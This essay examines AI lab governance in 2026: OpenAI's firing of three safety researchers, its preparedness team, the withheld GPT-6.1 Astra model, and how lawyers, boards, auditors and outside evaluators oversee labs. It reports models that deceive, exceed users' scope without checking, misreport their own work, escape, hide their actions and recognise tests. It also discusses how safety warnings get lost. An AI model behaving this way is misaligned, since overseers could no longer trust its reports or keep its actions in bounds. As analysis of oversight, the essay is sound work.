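Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers replied a week later in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

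OpenAI said publicly that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what each person had done.

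Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter, denied acting outside their jobs and gave three quite different accounts:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He has said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that board members and top executives knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
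- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. When she later opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

According to the letter, "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI calls its policies clear. Both descriptions could be partly right, because a rule against sharing confidential information can be clear in general but leave it unclear what an employee may tell an evaluator the company has invited in. This ambiguity would help explain Korbak's case and perhaps Balesni's, but not Wang's, which she describes as mainly an IT failure.

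Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished serious carelessness or made an example of people who were doing their jobs. They would need to see the policies in force at the time, the material each researcher shared or opened, and any approvals they had. The timing proves little, because the researchers' work on an investigation that embarrassed the company also gave them more opportunities to mishandle sensitive information.

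It isn't public whether OpenAI's lawyers or compliance officers ran the investigation. Either would be a natural choice, and at Anthropic a compliance officer's job includes internal investigations. If they did run it, the staff a researcher might have gone to with a safety warning were also gathering the evidence for dismissing researchers. The remaining researchers would then have reason to be careful about what they tell the legal department, even if its investigation was fair.

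### When information rules silence people

An AI lab needs some rules about what its safety staff can share. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent escape, and an unreleased design could be very valuable to a competitor. In their letter, the three researchers mention a leak to the news site The Information about new designs that might make models harder to monitor. They deny being the source and say the article hurt their work.

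Unclear rules can stop people from sharing even what they are allowed to share. Suppose a researcher exchanges 50 messages a month with an outside evaluator, and each has a 1% chance of later looking like a breach. The chance that at least one will is about 39% a month. If written guidance cut the risk to 0.1% per message, the monthly chance would be about 5%. A researcher who faces the higher risk and has seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably send fewer messages, and the evaluator may never hear about an important result.

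Korbak and colleagues fear this. Two of the requests in their letter concern what insiders may tell outsiders. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise of ongoing access for independent evaluators.

In an opinion article, Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. According to the article, OpenAI told Balesni that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is accurate, OpenAI was worried about how much he talked to these organizations, as well as about any particular secret. The company could reply that agreeing to give evaluators access doesn't mean letting each employee decide what to share.

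A dismissal over how someone handled information is also harder to contest than one over a safety objection. A researcher fired for calling a model unsafe can point to her test results, but those results don't help her if the company accuses her of mishandling a document. SB 53 may not protect her if she shared the document with a non-profit evaluator, because it covers only reports to public authorities and to people inside the company.

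Good lawyers could have reduced the confusion before the investigation began by writing one page that named the people who would deal with METR, the records METR could see, and someone to answer doubtful cases within a day. Written approval would also protect the researcher if an executive later objected. But a lawyer trying to limit the company's liability might write a page that lets METR see very little. It would help if the page also let staff give METR an unfavourable test result without asking the executives responsible for the model.

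Many safety staff seem willing to speak. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, though it is easier to sign something with hundreds of colleagues than to object alone to a research director's project. Others leave, like David Robinson, who published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026 about his resignation from OpenAI. A public resignation can alert outsiders, as those at Twitter did, but the company loses someone who might have objected to the next model. An in-house lawyer who resigns must still keep the company's secrets, so she can tell the public much less about why she left.

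### Whether OpenAI still had a preparedness team

Executives can also weaken a safety team by reorganising it. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and added that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff on existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

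OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Constantin notes that nobody disputes the arrangement, so the disagreement is mostly about whether several specialists with the same boss are a team. They can work well if Jain or someone under her compares what they find. But OpenAI had recently struggled to compare findings across teams, since the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know what another team had seen in May. A model that escapes by hacking and then hides what it did raises more than one kind of risk, and each specialist might see only part of the problem.

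The three subjects in OpenAI's reply don't include loss of control, although other staff may have covered it. Balesni, for example, worked on alignment evaluations. A lawyer or compliance officer could help here without any technical skill by asking who is responsible for each danger listed in the company's framework.

A lab needs lawyers to handle contracts and lawsuits, so it can reorganise its safety team much more easily than it can do without its legal department. The legal department is therefore more secure, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to it about safety.

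### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence that a safety team can stop a release came days before the dismissals. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done.

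OpenAI doesn't appear to have named the person who made the decision. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Jain defended the decision publicly, so it probably followed her team's advice, and she may have made it herself. It is also unclear whether lawyers took part. They would have had something to contribute, because OpenAI was under investigation in California and a deceptive model could have led to more lawsuits.

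Holding the model back was expensive. Jackson notes that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He doubts the decision was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold it back. Safety staff will find it harder to hold back a model that customers would love and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

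The decision covered only release, and Jackson reports that OpenAI would keep using the same underlying model to build later versions while it worked on the failings. The episode therefore doesn't show that safety staff can stop development. Even so, no lab's lawyers are publicly known to have held back a finished model.

OpenAI held back the model and fired the researchers within about three days. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but they are also what one would expect from a company that takes its own test results seriously and wants close control over who else hears about them.

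### One warning, from test to decision

Astra's hacking result in August led to a pause because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards at that level, even for internal use. The researchers didn't have to persuade executives from scratch that the result mattered. The two poor results for GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have been less clear-cut, since doing worse than the previous model doesn't obviously break any rule.

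A lawyer could make such a result harder to ignore. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI, whose Frontier Governance Framework promises to assign a risk tier for loss of control, finds that a new model keeps exceeding its permissions. She can tell the research director that this is worrying. A lawyer can add that the company publicly promised to assess this danger, that SB 53 requires it to keep that promise, and that nobody has assigned the tier. The director would have to answer both a technical and a legal objection. The warning could still get lost at any step before a decision.

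| Step | How the warning can get lost |
|---|---|
| A researcher tests the model and finds that it exceeds its permissions | The model recognises the test and behaves well, or the researcher blames a fault in the test |
| She tells a product lawyer | She thinks the problem is purely technical, or fears breaking an information rule |
| The lawyer connects the result to a published promise | The promise is too vague, or the lawyer softens the result to protect the company |
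| They write to the head of safety and the general counsel | One of the two replies that the test was faulty or the promise doesn't apply, and the matter ends there |
| An executive decides whether to pause the work | The executive accepts the risk or has the framework rewritten |
| Staff keep the work paused until the safeguards are ready | Someone restarts it under another name |

The researcher and the lawyer should both stay involved until the decision is made. If the general counsel calls the test faulty, the researcher can respond, but the lawyer probably can't. The lawyer can also point to the sentence in the framework that forbids the work if the head of safety thinks it can continue, whereas the researcher may have to accept the head of safety's reading. A short joint note with the raw test result attached would also make it harder for either boss to understate the problem to executives.

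Working together helps lawyers and safety teams least when an executive is deciding whether to pause work. Neither can force a pause, and both may depend on that executive for their jobs. The lawyer's argument does make it harder to continue, because the executive would have to break a law or publicly change a promise.

Requiring safety researchers and lawyers to work together could do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers acting alone get 10% of dangerous projects stopped, and researchers working with lawyers get 20% stopped. If every warning had to go through the legal department, and 60% stalled there because lawyers were busy, cautious or worried about creating evidence, only 8% of dangerous projects would be stopped. Researchers should therefore be free to send a warning straight to the head of safety or the board and copy in a lawyer, who can add the legal argument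 while executives read the test result.

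## How boards, internal auditors and outside evaluators compare

A lawyer or safety researcher who gets a warning to the board of directors has reached people who can overrule the chief executive. But directors usually work part-time and learn about the company mostly from the executives they oversee. Internal auditors and outside evaluators can tell them more, but normally can't stop anything themselves.

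### What directors must try to find out

Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a health care company. Directors breach it if they set up no system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it (Food Safety News, 2019). Directors, like officers, are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

Between 1996 and 2019, virtually no such suit got past a motion to dismiss, according to Legal Dive. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let one go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in the company's ice cream had killed three people in 2015, and Blue Bell recalled everything it had made and nearly went bankrupt (Dechert, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim*, 2019). The company had food safety policies and nominally met federal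 monitoring requirements, but its board had no food safety committee, no regular process for hearing about food safety from managers, and no schedule for discussing it (JD Supra). The court said a board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable system (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

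Model safety is probably as central to an AI lab's business as food safety is to an ice cream maker's. Directors who never asked about safety tests would be taking a legal risk, especially now that SB 53 requires labs to follow their safety frameworks. But directors can meet their oversight duty without learning much. WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019) points out that Delaware courts don't examine afterwards how effective a board's oversight system was. A quarterly safety presentation might well be enough, even if executives omitted the most alarming result.

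Boeing's directors have faced such suits twice. After the two 737 MAX crashes, a court let shareholders' claims go ahead, and the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The board had by then created an aerospace safety committee, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026). In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of another MAX in flight, and eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, alleging that the board had ignored warnings and approved production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely. The Court of Chancery dismissed their claims on August 13, 2026. The shareholders needed specific facts suggesting "intentional dereliction of duty" or conscious disregard, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported. The directors had received many reports on manufacturing risks, but the judge found nothing in them that had alerted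 the directors to continuing lawbreaking or impending disaster.

The Boeing ruling gives a lab's directors good reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but little legal reason to question them. Liability also seems to be rare. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware Caremark decision and found that the doctrine is much more prominent than its modest legal effect justifies. The first full Caremark trial, over Blue Bell, ended only in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about how problems reached them had "raised the court's eyebrows".

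In-house lawyers can make some use of the rule against consciously ignoring warnings. In September 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed part of a suit over illegal overdraft practices at Regions to proceed. The bank had paid $191 million over the practices without admitting the findings, and the critical warning sign had come from a whistleblower. If a lawyer sent an AI lab's directors a dated memo saying that a training run was breaking SB 53, it would likewise be hard for them to claim later that they didn't know. The memo would also put pressure on senior executives, who owe a similar duty under the McDonald's ruling.

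### Sam Altman's removal and return

On November 17, 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six directors made the decision, and no investor could veto it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement.

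Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its researchers or pay for its computers without investors. In Kraakman's terms, the employees were withholding their cooperation from the board. Many also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

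The directors had also struggled to get information about the company. Helen Toner, one of those who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors had heard complaints, including about the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) cites reports that directors felt Altman had withheld important information, but cautions that many details aren't public.

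Toner also said that a lawyer for OpenAI had told the directors they could be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart. She disagreed, because the non-profit's mission came first. A company's lawyers might restrain its executives, but they can also put pressure on a board that is trying to do so.

The crisis is weaker evidence about an ordinary safety decision. An outside law firm later concluded that the directors, who gave employees hardly any explanation, hadn't acted out of concern about product safety. Pausing one training run also threatens people's jobs much less than firing a popular chief executive. The 394 OpenAI employees' signatures on the Pacing the Frontier petition suggest that many staff might support a pause if directors could show them an alarming test result.

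### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI's board created a safety committee that included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee became independent of management that September. According to The Decoder, its chair was then Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, and its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general agreed not to object on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). A deputy general counsel signed it for OpenAI. It covers the committee in some detail:

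- The committee belongs to the non-profit, which appoints the company's directors.
- The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

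OpenAI's managers can't override the committee when it halts a release. No lawyer or compliance officer at an AI lab is known to have that much power. The non-profit's board could presumably narrow the committee's authority, but it would have to notify the attorney general first.

The committee's power over training is less certain. The agreement describes the committee's oversight as covering "model development and deployment", which supports a broad reading, but the strongest measure it mentions is halting a release. The contract between the company and the non-profit might settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published it. This matters because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a committee that could only halt releases could not have prevented the attack.

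Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, which is a weaker step than a refusal. He said that its questions had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony and adds that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the agents' escapes before the attack. Its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. But the agreement requires the company to give the non-profit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the non-profit's board decides. So the board could insist on a few engineers who read test records and answer only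 to the committee.

The board may not want to insist, because most of its members also run the company. Nine of the non-profit's 11 directors sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who is not on the company's board. The same requirement appears in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

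The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said this publicly on his first day, so he is probably willing to object in a meeting.

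The agreement gives OpenAI's chief compliance officer a small role. Every year, he and outside lawyers must train the directors who sit on both boards to understand that their duties are to the mission. Lecturing the people who oversee his employer is awkward, but the training lets him tell them directly that they may not consider investors' returns when deciding safety questions. A director who has heard this will find it harder to vote for a risky launch because of the money.

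### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and under the original design they choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees.

The trust can affect a training run only indirectly. Trustees worried about a run would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to instruct the chief executive. That could easily take longer than the run. The trust is better suited to choosing directors who will listen when a lawyer or safety researcher warns them.

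The 2023 design also lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This may prevent a fight between investors and trustees that destroys the company. But enough investors acting together could also remove the restraint when it cost them the most.

### Three lines of responsibility

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. People in the first line do the work that creates the risk and are responsible for managing it. The second line gives them expert help and monitors and challenges their work. Internal auditors, the third line, check the other two and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett notes that critics have attacked the model but that most listed companies use it.

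At an AI lab, the research director and the engineers running a training run are in the first line. Compliance officers belong in the second line, a term Anthropic uses for some of the procedures its AI compliance officer runs. In-house lawyers fit the second line less neatly. They do second-line work when they tell a research director that a test breaks a rule, but when they draft the company's defence after the test goes wrong, they are protecting it from the consequences. Safety teams can be in both lines. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is partly responsible for whether it does, so someone else should test it.

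Executives who report to the board on a risk may tell it what they think it wants to hear. Neither lawyers nor directors can solve this problem alone, so internal auditors are supposed to check what the executives report. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a model's hacking ability is below the danger threshold, and the head of internal audit would then tell the directors whether the testing method justifies that claim. Auditors could also compare the raw test result with the version the board received after lawyers edited it.

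### The case for internal audit at AI labs

Schuett argues that AI labs should have internal auditors. They could ask why a lab hadn't tested for some danger, and challenge researchers who explain away a bad result on a model they built. They could also check whether the lab follows its safety framework. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and the paperwork may look complete even if they aren't. Auditors would therefore attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents.

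He also suggests that whistleblowers could report to auditors, since managers don't control the auditors. That might reassure an employee who is afraid to use a channel run by the legal department.

In other industries, studies have associated internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so the auditors may not have caused all of the improvement. Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as its auditors' ability to spot bad practices. The last limit may be the most serious for AI, because an auditor who doesn't understand how a model might cheat on a test can't tell whether the test is any good.

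*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), discusses how to design such a function. Auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions about it. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts and can delay releases, and the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Decision-making procedures change more slowly and are cheaper to audit. Auditors examining those procedures might have asked who was allowed to let OpenAI's hacking test continue after the June 27 alert, and whether that person knew what another team had seen in May.

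Audits can also find faults too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If a safeguard stops working on a random day, an annual audit will find the fault after about six months on average, by which time the lab may have released one or two more models. A quarterly audit would find it after about six weeks. Continuous auditing would find it sooner but would interrupt researchers more.

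They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The auditors would see sensitive material as each review requires, perhaps in a secure room from which nothing can be removed. They note that outside checks of AI labs have mostly covered particular capabilities and safeguards, and that models used internally before release remain largely unexamined. Internal use would therefore be a good place for auditors to start.

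Going public doesn't guarantee that a lab will have internal auditors who examine safety. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, doesn't. Even when a company has internal auditors, they may spend most of their time on financial controls.

### How the European code divides the work

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies a version of the three lines model to severe AI risks. Companies that sign it must divide four responsibilities among their staff and governing bodies. The code suggests who should hold each one, and a company that follows the suggestions is presumed to comply.

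| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces severe risks | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks that the work creates | Executives who run that work, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the people who manage the risks and checking on them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or product development |
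| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

Legal and compliance staff fit best under support and monitoring. The code's most useful rule for them is that the executive in charge of monitoring must not also run the research. A compliance officer working for that executive therefore wouldn't depend on the research director for her pay. But the code doesn't give her a veto, and the executive she works for still answers to the chief executive.

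Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can decide how to organise and staff the assurance work. A determined lab could give its auditors full access to test records, while a reluctant one could appoint an auditor who only reads policies. A lawyer who helps draft the arrangement can influence which of these happens.

### Evaluators who come in from outside

Outside evaluators don't depend on a lab's managers for promotion, and many know more about testing models than its directors or lawyers do. But they need the lab's permission for access. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers found the terms much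 narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says its staff get six weeks on site, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, controls its report, and can say publicly what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete findings. So the committee, but not the public, would learn of anything alarming Transluce found in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

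Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

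Some secrecy is reasonable, but evaluators can't easily judge what they haven't seen. Employees who remember the three dismissed researchers may hesitate to tell them about it. In-house lawyers usually negotiate agreements like these, and they could insist that every evaluator be able to go directly to the safety committee, as Transluce can.

### The six groups on the five conditions

The ratings below are judgments about a typical leading lab, not measurements. They cover dangerous work that may or may not be illegal, at any stage from training to release. The row on internal auditors assumes the lab has some and lets them examine its AI work.

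| Group | Finding out in time | Having a ground to object | Being willing to object | Reaching someone able to act | The work being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyers | Poor: they depend on what researchers tell them, especially about internal use | Fair: strong if the work breaks a law or binding promise, weak if it doesn't | Fair: they tend to resist clear illegality but tolerate much else | Good: the general counsel can go to the board, and sometimes must | Poor: managers can usually overrule their advice |
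| Compliance officers | Fair: required checks and records bring them information, but mostly after the fact | Fair: they can show that staff skipped a check, but not easily that a check was inadequate | Fair: raising breaches is their job, but managers usually control their pay | Fair: some brief the board, while others need a boss's permission | Poor: none is known to be able to halt a run over the chief executive's objection |
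| Safety teams | Good: they run the tests and see the alerts, though models can hide what they do | Good: they can object to danger itself, though others may dispute the evidence | Fair: many speak up, but the dismissals at OpenAI may deter others | Fair: their leaders can reach executives, but they have no settled duty to go to the board | Fair: they can interrupt some work, but executives may be able to restart it |
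| Boards | Poor: directors are part-time and rely on executives | Good: they can reject work that is legal but too dangerous | Fair: they rarely face liability for inaction, and many have ties to the business | Good: they can instruct the chief executive directly | Fair: OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but its power over training is unclear, and staff or investors may resist |
| Internal auditors | Fair: they can have wide access, but periodic audits may come too late | Fair: they can compare practice with the framework, but may lack the expertise to judge a model | Fair: the board protects them, but senior managers can capture them | Good: they report directly to the board | Poor: they can only report and recommend |
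| Outside evaluators | Fair: they have the expertise, but the lab controls what they see and when | Good: they can object to a dangerous result even if the work is legal | Good: they don't work for the lab's managers, though they may want to be invited back | Fair: Transluce can go to OpenAI's safety committee, but other evaluators may have no such route | Poor: the lab doesn't need their approval to continue |
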